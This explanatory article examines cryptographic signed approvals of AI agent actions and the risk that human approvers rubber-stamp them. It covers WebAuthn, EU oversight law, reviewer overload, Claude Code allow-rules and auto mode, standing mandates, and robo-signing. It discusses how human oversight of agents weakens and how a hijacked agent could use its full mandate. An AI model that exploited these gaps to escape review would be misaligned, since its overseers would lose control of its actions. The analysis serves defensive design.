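# Cryptographic proof of human approval and the rubber-stamp problem

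## What a signed approval is and what makes it a rubber stamp

A signed approval is a record of a specific request, signed with a person's private cryptographic key so that others can check it with the matching public key. Organizations increasingly want such records when software is about to act for them, especially if it is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. In an ordinary case, a company's agent handles supplier invoices. The agent prepares a transfer of €48,200 and submits it for approval. A manager (the approver) glances at a summary on a laptop and taps a security key in the USB port, and the transfer goes through. A year later, an auditor (the verifier, who could also be a regulator or a rival) pulls the record and checks the signature.

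If the company built the system properly, the auditor can be confident that the manager's key signed this transfer, with this amount and this account number. But the auditor can't tell whether the manager read the account number, because the record looks the same either way. The company presumably wanted a human in the process so that someone would read these details.

### The cryptography in plain words

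A signed approval starts with two large numbers that a device generates together, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. Nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public key on today's computers. CADE's *W3C publishes Web Authentication Level 3 as a web standard* describes a login in which the website holds the public key and the user's device proves that it has the private key without sending it.

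A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. In the most common version it is 256 bits long, however long the data is. Changing one digit of the account number changes the whole hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second payment request with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the request.

A digital signature is a number computed from the private key and the hash. The verifier takes the archived request, computes its hash afresh and runs a check with the public key. If *m* is the request and *H* the hash function, the two steps are:

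*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*) = true or false

"True" means that something able to use the private key signed exactly this *m*. Neither formula includes whether a person read *m*.

An authenticator, such as the manager's security key or a phone, holds the private key and signs when someone uses it. The web standard for authenticators is the World Wide Web Consortium's *Web Authentication*, or WebAuthn. Under this standard, the private key should never leave the authenticator's control, and even the owner should never see it. The standard also permits software authenticators that keep keys on a server, so calling something an authenticator doesn't guarantee that it has a tamper-resistant chip.

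A passkey is a private key that people use in place of a password. Under the WebAuthn standard, an authenticator holds the key. Some passkeys stay on one device, while others sync to several through a backup service. A passkey signs a challenge that a website sends, and a payment system has to tie that challenge to the payment. The current version of WebAuthn, Level 3, became final on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026).

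Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about itself. When the manager first enrolls the security key, the device can sign the new public key with a second private key that identifies the manufacturer. The company can then tell a genuine device from an imitation. Some authenticators only "self-attest", meaning that they sign with the private key that matches the new public key, which gives the company no evidence about who made the device.

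A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor isolated from the main operating system, so malware on the laptop shouldn't be able to read or alter what runs there. The processor can attest to the code inside by signing its hash, which a verifier compares with the hash of the program it expected. This identifies the program but doesn't show whether its approval screen is well designed.

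### Rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving a request without examining it, so that the approver would have let a bad request through too. For example, a manager who taps to approve a legitimate payment to a supplier has rubber-stamped it if, in the same circumstances, they would also have approved it with a fraudster's account number in place of the supplier's.

Bayes' rule gives the value of an approval in these terms:

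odds that an approved request is bad = odds that any request is bad × P(approve | bad) / P(approve | good)

Suppose that one payment request in 100 is bad. If a manager approves every request, one in 100 approved payments is bad. If a manager refuses 80% of the bad payments and mistakenly refuses 2% of the good ones, about one in 490 approved payments is bad. The second manager still approves about 97% of requests, so the difference between the two managers would be easy to miss in a log, and a single approval would look the same from either.

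A request can be bad in different ways, and an approver may catch some and miss others. A manager who stops any payment over budget but never looks at account numbers provides some protection against overspending but none against invoice fraud. So it makes little sense to ask whether someone rubber-stamps in general. One has to name the faults the approver is meant to catch and check that the request contains enough information for a careful person to catch them.

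An honest error differs from a rubber stamp because the approver's decision still depends on what is in the request. A manager who compares the invoice, the contract and the account number may be fooled by a good forgery, perhaps through no fault of their own, but would have refused a cruder one.

Approval time is also a poor guide to whether someone reviewed a request. Someone who approves the monthly office rent in three seconds may be justified in doing so, having recognized the landlord, the amount and the date, and would have stopped if the amount had doubled. Someone else may open a request, go for coffee and approve it without reading it when they return, and the log will show eleven minutes.

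A harder case is the manager who taps to approve an invoice without looking because they know the accounts department has already matched it to the order. This may be a sensible use of the manager's time, but it is still a rubber stamp by the definition above. The label seems right, because an auditor reading the record would count two checks when only one was done. If the company is satisfied with the accounts department's check, it can stop requiring the manager's approval.

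### A ladder of claims

People usually cite a signed approval as evidence of more than the signature check establishes. For example, W3C's WebAuthn standard defines user consent as agreement with what one is being asked, and adds that it "encompasses reading and understanding prompts". The standard then treats a physical gesture as the usual way to indicate consent. The simplest gesture, a touch, yields a yes or a no, and the data records that touch without showing whether the user understood the prompt.

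It helps to separate the claims that someone might make about the manager's tap, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. An enrolled key signed the request. The signature check settles this, provided that the company has a trustworthy list of which public key belongs to whom.

2. The authorized person was there. A valid signature is compatible with an assistant tapping a borrowed security key while the manager is on holiday. A PIN or a fingerprint narrows the field, but several people can know one PIN or enroll their fingers on one device. W3C warns for this reason that the "same user" might not always be the same natural person.

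3. The screen showed them the true request. The manager looks at a display and the authenticator signs data, and these can come apart. Malware, or just a careless summary, can put €482 on the screen while the data for signature contains €48,200. The manager is then present, attentive and wrong. Signing data whose meaning the signer cannot see or has not checked is called blind signing.

4. They had time to read it. A faithful display that stays up for one second is no use to anyone. Evidence here means timestamps, and whoever controls the clock can alter them.

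5. They would notice something wrong. Time on screen is compatible with a manager who is on the phone throughout. This claim also concerns requests that the agent never sent, so no record of the present payment can establish it, however detailed. The evidence has to come from how the approver handles other requests, some of them bad.

6. They understood it. A manager can catch a wrong total by comparing two numbers without knowing what the payment is for, or why it matters that the supplier wants the money before delivery. Understanding means knowing what the request would do and why that matters, well enough to answer questions about it.

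7. They deliberated. A manager may understand a payment perfectly and approve it because the finance director has made clear that nobody refuses these. Deliberation means weighing reasons for and against, with refusal a real possibility.

The ladder's order reflects evidence more than strict logic. A manager who negotiated the contract last week may understand the payment in two seconds, so a short review time is a reason for suspicion but not proof. A failure low on the ladder does more damage than one higher up. If the screen showed a different payment, any understanding or deliberation was about that payment. Cryptography and hardware provide most of the evidence up to and including the display. From reading time onward, the evidence is about behavior, and a better security key doesn't strengthen it.

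Rubber-stamping means, most directly, that the approver would not notice if something were wrong. An organization that only wants protection against fraudulent payments could reasonably require just that the approver notice problems, but one that wants a person to take responsibility for a judgment also needs the approver to understand the decision and deliberate about it.

### What the law asks beyond a click

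Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Article 14 of its AI Act set standards for human review that a click alone would not meet. Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals, and Article 14 concerns systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many hiring systems. Probably neither covers the supplier payment, but a company whose agent screens job applicants could well fall under both. Even where they don't apply, they are a useful guide to what lawmakers and regulators think real review consists of.

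Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" with legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions, such as explicit consent, come with safeguards that include a right to human intervention. Companies therefore have a motive to put a person in the process and call the decision human. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes European regulators' guidelines, which say that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies a machine's profile of a person without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

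Under Article 22, a rubber-stamped decision therefore counts legally as one that no human took. Under the same guidelines, the organization should record how much a human is involved, and at what stage, in its impact assessment, the document it prepares before risky processing. A signed approval is good evidence of the stage but very weak evidence of how much the human was involved.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed Britain's version of the GDPR. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office or ICO (2026), consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) quotes the definition of a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the draft as requiring a reviewer who has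 real authority, understands the basis of the automated output and can challenge or override it. On that reading, the requirements as written reach the upper part of the ladder.

The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* (2026) says these employers did not realise they were doing so. Thirty conversations can't establish how common this is, and the ICO said only that it was "likely". But employers willing to discuss their hiring with a regulator might be more careful than average.

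Under the GDPR, a human reviewer can take a decision outside the scope of Article 22. Under the AI Act, however, human involvement does not change a system's high-risk status, as Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains from the Commission's draft of May 2026. Human oversight is one of the requirements for a high-risk system.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, puts the main duty on the provider, the firm that supplies the system. The provider must deliver the system so that the people who oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limits and to interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically), to disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation,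 and to stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These provisions are mostly about the overseer's capacity to review. As they are worded, a provider could supply excellent tools and a deployer could train its staff well, and the overseer might still approve a given output without reading it. The understanding that Article 14 mentions is also mainly of the system, not of the request on the screen. An expert on the payment agent's error rates may know nothing about this supplier.

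The Act comes closest to an approval procedure in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. A second person who approves a match because the first one did may not have verified it "separately". The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

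None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, a review of work on accountability for language models, give 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, sets two dates:

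| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses that Annex III of the Act lists, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly after it. The exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

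What will count as "effective" oversight is still undecided. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are non-binding and leave compliance with the high-risk requirements to later guidelines. Technical standards would help, because a system that meets an official harmonized standard is presumed to comply. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

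*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is truly effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough, as an unsolved problem. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that authors tend to invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. They also found that the governance literature does not measure oversight. An organization that sets up approvals now has to choose its own measures and be ready to defend them.

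## Choosing which decisions to put before a person

An organization can easily ask for more reviews than its approvers have time to give. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on limiting how much AI output reaches human reviewers, gives the condition for real review as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Here *V* is the number of requests in a period, *L* is the time an approver needs to review one request as thoroughly as the organization wants, and *C* is the approver time available in that period.

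Suppose an approver spends an entire eight-hour day reviewing requests and needs five minutes for each. *C* is 480 minutes, so *V* can be at most 96. If the agent sends 400 requests, reviewing them all properly would take 2,000 minutes, and the approver has 24% of that. The approver can review 96 properly and approve the other 304 without review, or spend 72 seconds on each, and both approaches produce 400 valid signatures.

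Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. Its arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the value of *L* is uncertain. A company can estimate *L* by timing careful people on a sample of its own requests. The sample should include some bad requests, because investigating a suspicious invoice takes longer than approving a clean one. *C* is smaller than the length of the working day suggests, since tired people review less well.

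Hiring more approvers only postpones overload if the load keeps growing. Naito calculates that when load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity buys 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). That argument concerns fields such as patents and litigation, where anyone can file. A company that runs its own agent is better placed because it can limit how many requests the agent raises.

### What happens when reviewers get less time

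The US Patent Office provides good evidence that a shortage of time changes decisions. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced the hours they could spend on each application. The data cover more than a million applications and about 9,000 examiners between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion cuts those hours by 10 to 15%. The allowance roughly halves between pay grades GS-7 and GS-14, for example from 45.1 to 23.4 hours for an application in artificial intelligence.

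As the same examiner rose from GS-7 to GS-14, the share of applications they granted went up by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis treats years of experience. To test whether senior examiners are simply better at recognizing good inventions, Frakes and Wasserman looked at US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Patents from GS-14 examiners were 7 points less likely to succeed at both offices than patents from GS-7 examiners. A foreign decision is an imperfect stand-in for validity, but the result is evidence against the idea that better judgment explains the higher grant rate. Promoted examiners also relied less on rejections for obviousness, which require piecing together several earlier documents and take the most time.

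Looser supervision at the top grades is another possible explanation, but it seems weak because grant rates also rose with the earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision. Within a grade, the rates tended to fall again over the years, and it is hard to see why supervisors would relax at a promotion and then slowly tighten up.

The effect is probably a different size for someone approving payments, since patent examiners spend hours on an application rather than seconds, but its direction may well be the same. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse has to grant it. An approval screen has a similar bias if approving takes one tap while refusing requires an explanation and holds up a colleague. A shortage of time therefore leads to more approvals, not just more errors in both directions.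 A company can remove some of the bias by letting unreviewed requests expire. The agent's work will then stall, which at least makes the shortage of time visible.

### How approvers cut the load themselves

People who receive too many approval requests find ways to reduce them. Claude Code, a coding agent, can ask its user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an "allow-rule", which lets certain shell commands run without asking. Five percent allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter has the same effect in practice, because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points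 every five weeks.

Sixty-two percent of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permissions altogether, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

Anthropic had a motive for publishing these numbers, since it was announcing an automated check to replace most of the prompts. But they are counts of settings and clicks, which leave less room for interpretation than most evidence about attention. A company that sets up approvals should expect its own staff to create rules that skip prompts if the software lets them. It should log every such rule, because an auditor who computes an approval rate from the remaining prompts will otherwise miss the requests the approver chose not to see.

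The automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, is one way to choose which actions to put before a person. A classifier examines each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Irreversibility seems a sensible criterion, because a person can correct a reversible mistake later. However, nobody sees the actions the classifier wrongly allows, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

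### Plans and single permissions

Claude Code also asks users to approve plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic presents the gap as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely, and it may mean that people pay attention to a few weighty decisions and click through the many small ones.

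The numbers alone can't establish this. A rejection rate depends on how many requests deserve rejection as well as on how carefully people look:

P(reject) = P(bad) × P(reject | bad) + P(good) × P(reject | good)

Suppose a user reviews plans and commands with equal care, refusing 90% of bad requests and 1% of good ones. If 43% of plans and 2% of commands are bad, the user rejects 39% of plans and 3% of commands. These rates match Anthropic's figures, so the gap could arise without any difference in attention.

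More plans are also quite likely to be "bad" in the sense that matters here. A plan gives the user far more to have opinions about than a request to list the files in a folder, and sending it back is the natural way to ask for a different approach. The people who ask for plans may also be more careful. Anthropic doesn't separate the plans that users stopped from those they sent back for a change, so most of the 39% could be requests for changes.

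It would help to have records that distinguish approving, editing and rejecting. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that keeps such records and checks for a valid approval record just before an agent acts. If most of the 39% turned out to be edits, that would still be evidence that people read plans, since it is hard to edit something without reading at least part of it, but not that they catch dangerous ones. Testing that would require putting the same fault into a plan and into a single command and comparing the catch rates. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command, supports the suspicion about single prompts but did not include plans.

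So the gap is weak evidence for fewer, weightier approvals, and the capacity condition is a better argument for them. An agent can also depart from a plan after it is approved. Someone who approves only the plan has approved a description of later actions, so the company needs some way to check that the actions match it.

### Batch signatures and reused approvals

Suppose the manager from the invoice example can spare two hours a day. That is enough for 24 five-minute reviews, so if the agent raises 400 requests, the company has to settle the remaining 376 another way.

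One option is a batch signature, a single signature over a list of hashes:

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*H*(*m*₁) ‖ *H*(*m*₂) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*m*ₙ)))

The symbol ‖ means that the hashes are joined end to end. Altering any payment invalidates the signature, so the auditor can confirm that a particular payment was on the list. The evidence that nobody altered a payment is as strong for 400 payments as for one, but the evidence that someone read it is much weaker, because one tap approves all 400.

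Approving requests as a batch can be reasonable when they are alike. A manager approving a payroll of 400 salaries might compare the total with last month's and look at the new names. The record should show that the manager reviewed the list, not the individual payments. It should also include the number of items and the review time, so that the auditor can calculate the average time per item.

A system can also reuse an old approval when the same request comes up again. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow this only if the approval policy hasn't changed, the new request matches the old one apart from trivial differences such as line endings, and the original reviewer's credentials are good enough for the new request. The system then writes a new record that points to the original decision. A reused approval can't serve as the source for another, which prevents long chains of copies.

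They tested the idea on 271,035 records of past human decisions, asking how many reviews reuse would have saved and how often it would have contradicted what the human actually did. (The records contain no credentials, so the test left out that condition.)

| Kind of decision | Reviews saved | Saved reviews where the human had decided differently |
|---|---|---|
| Merging code written by agents | 0.9% | about 4% |
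| Publishing machine translations | 16.8% | about 32% |
| Accepting writing suggestions | 72.0% | about 38% |

Reuse saved almost nothing for code, where exact repeats are rare. Where it saved a lot, the reused decision often differed from the human's. A difference isn't necessarily an error, since people may want the same sentence in one essay and not in another, but that is a reason to doubt that the two requests were really the same.

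Bindschaedler and colleagues also tried a looser rule that let short, low-risk translations skip review if they passed some automatic checks. In roughly 63% of the additional reviews skipped under this rule, the human had decided differently. The checks covered glossary terms, length and structure, but some of the human edits fixed clumsy phrasing or word order. The failure could be detected because each record included the rule behind the decision, a practice that seems worth copying even in a much simpler system.

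### Standing mandates

A batch signature covers requests that already exist. A standing mandate is one signed permission that covers later actions within stated limits, including actions that nobody has thought of yet. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, a design still under construction, sets out the fields such a document needs. For the invoice agent they might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
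| Identifier | A unique number that later records can cite |
| Principal | The finance manager, with a verifiable identity |
| Agent | The invoice agent's key, installation and model version |
| Scope | The payment tool, for suppliers on a list, up to €500 per payment and €400,000 in total |
| Conditions | Office hours only, for the purpose of paying suppliers |
| Validity | 1 to 31 March |
| Delegation | The agent may not pass the permission on |
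| Signature | The manager's signature over everything above |

Within the scope, the manager marks each permission "auto", "confirm" or "forbid". Software between the agent and its tools checks every call against the mandate. It allows an "auto" call that meets all the limits, sends a "confirm" call to a person, and refuses anything the mandate doesn't cover. No language model takes part in this check, so an agent can't get a call through by persuasion.

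The limit on the total matters because, without it, an agent could make any number of €500 payments. The *Payment Mandate* in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has separate fields for the range of a single payment and for the overall budget. The running total also has to be kept when the mandate changes. According to Dakota's documentation, replacing a mandate in its payment product used to give the agent a fresh budget without anyone noticing. The current version carries over the earlier spending.

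Records should distinguish actions taken under a mandate from actions a person approved individually. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a way to do this, though nobody has fully built the design yet. A person signs the hash of the mandate with an ordinary passkey, and every later action carries two flags. The flag "mb" means that the agent was acting within its mandate, and "ha" means that a human approved this specific action. Whenever "ha" is set, the record must include the approver's signature for that action, so a verifier doesn't have to take the flag on trust. An auditor could then count how many of the month's payments a person had approved individually. Ganesan warns that these individual approvals invite fatigue, and that only user studies can show whether people review them carefully.

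Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification for purchases by agents developed with Google, lets a verifier tell the two cases apart by who signed the final values instead of by a flag. In "immediate" mode, the user confirms the final purchase, as in "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99". The user's device signs the final values, and the agent only forwards the signature, which is valid for about 15 minutes. In "autonomous" mode, the user signs limits, as in "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". That signature is valid for between 24 hours and 30 days and names the agent's key, which the agent later uses to sign the actual purchase.

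The terms in Google's protocol, AP2, make this easier to get wrong. A mandate is "open" when it contains limits and "closed" when it covers one finalized checkout. But AP2 defines a closed mandate as recording the user's "(or agent's)" authorization, so "closed" doesn't mean that a person saw the purchase. Both schemes are now with the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, for standardization, according to its chief technology officer, Kaushik. The Alliance describes a biometric step that the consumer must complete before an agent can buy, but in autonomous mode that step may have happened up to 30 days earlier.

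### Are mandates better than many small approvals?

The case for mandates follows from the capacity condition. At five minutes each, the 376 routine payments would need more than 31 hours of review every day. If a mandate can settle them for a month, the manager can spend an afternoon on that mandate, consulting a colleague and arguing about the limits. That is much closer to deliberation than a 72-second review. The manager also keeps the two hours a day for the 24 payments outside the mandate, such as the €48,200 transfer.

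However, a single signature now puts €400,000 at risk, about eight times the amount of that transfer. Racioppi says that the worst a hijacked agent can do is use its full scope, so the manager should consider the full €400,000 when signing, not just the payments the agent is likely to make.

The main objection is that nobody can foresee everything that will fall within the limits. *Verifiable Intent — environment.\* Constraint Family* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has a valid mandate to buy shares when the exchange has halted trading. The paper proposes adding conditions about the state of the world, which software would check at the moment of purchase. These would catch halted exchanges and other problems that someone thought to list, but not an approved supplier that has just gone bankrupt, unless someone listed that too. According to Racioppi, the constraints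 limit an agent's authority but not its judgment.

Some limits are also hard for software to check. In Verifiable Intent, software enforces the amount, the payee and the merchant, but a product's brand, color and size are included only as information. An agent may therefore pass every check and still buy the wrong $250 racket from an approved shop.

People may also write mandates carelessly. Claude Code's allow-rules are in effect small standing mandates, and a rule that permits everything in Python limits the tool but nothing else. The users who wrote such rules were trying to avoid interruptions in the middle of their work. A finance manager with an afternoon set aside may do better, but there is little evidence either way. It would be prudent for someone other than the approver to set a mandate's maximum budget and duration, and for the mandate to go through the company's most careful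 review.

Mandates seem better for frequent, similar and reversible actions when the total at stake is low. Individual approval makes more sense for actions that are rare, large or hard to undo, provided they are few enough to satisfy the capacity condition.

### Robo-signing

In the US foreclosure scandal of 2010, people approved documents in bulk, though each document looked individually reviewed. In some states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's house, and an employee of the lender typically swears in an affidavit to knowing personally that the borrower is behind on the mortgage. Courts routinely decided these cases on the documents alone, so a great deal depended on the affidavit.

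The inspector general of the US housing department (HUD) investigated five large mortgage companies. Its report, *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), cites sworn testimony from a team leader at Ally Financial who signed 400 affidavits a day, and up to 10,000 a month, without checking the supporting documents. That is 72 seconds per affidavit over an eight-hour day. A comment under the Credit Slips post *HUD Inspector General fills in some details on robo-signing and other abuses* (2012) quotes an account of another manager, who checked that her name was on each document and then signed. She estimated that she signed 100 in half an hour or less, which is at most 18 seconds each.

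The companies had chosen these people to sign, and they did sign, so a cryptographic signature would have verified. The documents were false because they claimed personal knowledge that the signers didn't have. Some of the figures were wrong too. American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers* reports that, of 36 cases at JPMorgan Chase, the inspector general found documentation of the amount owed in only four, and the amount was inaccurate in three of those.

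The five companies had used these flawed processes for 34,357 insurance claims, for which the government paid more than $4.1 billion. In February 2012 they agreed to a proposed $25 billion settlement with the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general over a range of foreclosure violations. The terms required anyone signing an affidavit to have personally reviewed reliable evidence of the default.

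Managers at Wells Fargo had known about the problem for years. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) found that some employees signed up to 600 documents a day and that most checked only that their own name was typed correctly. Staff told senior managers that they couldn't handle the workload. Management responded in March 2008 by cutting the processing time from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. An email asked signers to set aside 30 minutes a day, in which they often had to sign more than 100 affidavits.

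One mid-level manager then tried to find out how many people the job really needed. She and her staff began a two-week trial in which they read and verified each affidavit before signing it. Within a few days the backlog was so large that senior management noticed and told her to go back to signing without reading.

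## Tying the approval to an authorized person

The robo-signers were at least the people their companies had picked to sign. A company that accepts approvals from a security key can't be sure that an authorized person gave them, because anyone who holds the key can tap it.

Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, co-wrote a 2026 post for Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey security key, about how people can approve what AI agents do. The post gives the example of a message that reads "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X," but doesn't describe exactly what the key signs. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) specifies a format in enough detail to follow such a request from the agent to the auditor. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Schrock submitted it as an individual,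 and the IETF had not adopted it as of August 2026.

### From the request to the signature

The company's approval software first writes the request in a fixed format, with the type of action, the amount, the currency, the receiving account, the agent that asked and the time. Without a fixed format, two programs could list the same fields in a different order and produce different hashes for the same payment. The account number matters more than the name because, if the request contained only "Vendor X", an agent could fill in any account afterwards without affecting the signature.

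The software hashes the request and puts the hash in a second record, which Schrock calls the authorization context. The context names the approver, the company policy that requires the approval and the payment system that may act on it. It also contains random numbers and an expiry time, 15 minutes after issue in Schrock's example. The software then hashes the context.

That second hash becomes the WebAuthn challenge. In an ordinary login, the challenge is a string of random bytes that lets the website check that the response is new. Here it also ties the signature to the payment. The approver's browser combines the challenge with the web address of the page that asked for the signature, hashes the result and sends the hash to the authenticator.

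The authenticator waits for a touch and may also ask for a PIN or a fingerprint. It then adds at least 37 bytes of its own: a 32-byte hash of the website's domain, one byte of flags and a four-byte counter. It signs these together with the hash from the browser. Leaving out minor fields, the whole chain is:

*h* = *H*(request)

*c* = *H*(*h*, approver, policy, payment system, random numbers, expiry)

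*d* = *H*(*c*, web address)

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*H*(domain) ‖ flags ‖ counter ‖ *d*))

A change to the amount carries through all four lines, so the signature no longer matches. The authenticator receives only a hash of the browser's data, not the amount, and W3C describes it as "otherwise not interested" in the data's contents. A security key without a screen cannot distinguish a $500,000 transfer from a login. Whether the manager's laptop showed the true amount is a separate problem.

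### What each signed field supports

| Signed field | Who fills it in | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the request | Approval software | The signature belongs to this payment |
| Approver's name | Approval software | Whom the company asked, but not who answered |
| Payment system | Approval software | No other system should accept the approval |
| Random number for this attempt | Payment system | The signature is new, and the system can refuse a second use |
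| Expiry time | Approval software | When the approval lapses |
| Web address | Browser | The request came from the company's page, not an imitation |
| Hash of the domain | Authenticator | The key belongs to this website |
| Flags | Authenticator | A touch, a PIN or biometric check, and whether the key can sync |
| Counter | Authenticator | A warning that someone may have copied the key |

To check all this a year later, the auditor needs the full request, the context, the browser's data and the authenticator's bytes. If the company archived only the signature and the words "approved by finance manager", the auditor has nothing to recompute. The auditor should also take the public key from a list they trust, never from the record alone, because a forger would include their own key.

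Some checks depend on information that may be missing, such as whether the company had revoked the key. When it is missing, Schrock's procedure returns a separate result, "indeterminate". That seems better than treating missing information as a pass, which can easily happen by accident in software.

The time of signing isn't in the table because the authenticator doesn't sign it. Schrock's format has a "signed_at" field, but it sits outside the data that the approver's key signs. The auditor can still work out a range, because someone must have made the signature after the payment system issued the random number and before it accepted the signature. In Schrock's example, the payment system issued the number at 17:21:05 and accepted the signature at 17:25:02, which gives a range of 3 minutes and 57 seconds. This assumes that the payment system's clock is right and that nobody has altered its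 records.

A signature also can't show that a payment happened only once. A copy of the approval verifies as well as the original, so the payment system has to keep a list of the random numbers it has already accepted. It must look up each number and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise two servers could check at the same moment, both find the number unused, and both pay Vendor X, for a total of a million dollars. Schrock notes that this protection covers only systems that share the same list.

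The counter should rise each time the authenticator signs, so a value that fails to rise may mean that a second copy of the key exists. It may also mean that the device malfunctioned or that two responses arrived out of order. W3C warns that a mismatch doesn't show whether the original or the copy signed. Some authenticators always leave the counter at zero.

### A touch, or a PIN or fingerprint as well

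W3C calls a touch on the key a test of "user presence". Requiring a touch prevents malware on the manager's laptop from signing payments until somebody touches the key, but the sensor doesn't check who that person is.

"User verification" adds a check such as a PIN or a fingerprint. The authenticator does the check itself and sends the company a single flag, which is the same whichever method the person used. W3C says this doesn't give the company "a concrete identification of the user". Two approvals with the flag set indicate only that the same "user" made both, and W3C's use of that word can cover several people who share an authenticator.

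Requiring a PIN for a $500,000 transfer seems worth the few extra seconds. Someone who finds the security key in a drawer can't use it without the PIN, and the key can limit the number of guesses. A fingerprint is harder to lend than a PIN, which the manager can give to someone over the phone. Touching the key without a PIN or fingerprint check is more convenient for frequent approvals, but a standing mandate would suit many of those better.

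A company can lose user verification by accident. WebAuthn's default setting is "preferred", which lets an approval go through even if the authenticator didn't check a PIN or fingerprint. To prevent this, the company has to choose "required" and check the user verification flag in every response.

If a company enrolled a key with a touch alone and the key later reports a PIN check, the company doesn't know who chose the PIN. W3C therefore tells companies not to rely on the first such report, and recommends confirming the change by another method of similar strength. A company that skips this step could treat the assistant's PIN as evidence that the manager used the key.

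### One device or several

A manager whose passkey syncs between devices can replace a lost phone, sign in to the backup service and approve payments again. If the key existed only on the lost phone, the company would have to enroll a new key, and an impostor could exploit that process by posing as a manager who had lost a phone.

However, a synced key may be on devices the company has never seen, such as a tablet the manager's family uses at home. Anyone who can get into the backup account may also be able to install the key on their own device. A key that stays on one device narrows down who could have signed. W3C's illustrations pair synced passkeys with consumers and single-device keys with employees, and Schrock recommends device-bound keys for approvals. That seems right for large payments, provided the company enrolls a spare key in advance so that a loss doesn't lead to a rushed replacement.

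One flag shows whether a key can sync. The authenticator sets this permanently when it creates the key, so an auditor can confirm it from any later approval. Another flag shows whether the key is currently backed up.

Some products avoid the problem of devices by signing on the approver's behalf. The manager logs in and clicks, and the vendor's server signs with a key the vendor holds. Schrock's draft includes this design only to describe older systems and tells verifiers to treat the result as the vendor's assertion, not the approver's signature. A company buying an approval product should ask who holds the private key, since an approval can be called "cryptographically signed" whether the approver or the vendor holds it.

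### Whether to require attestation

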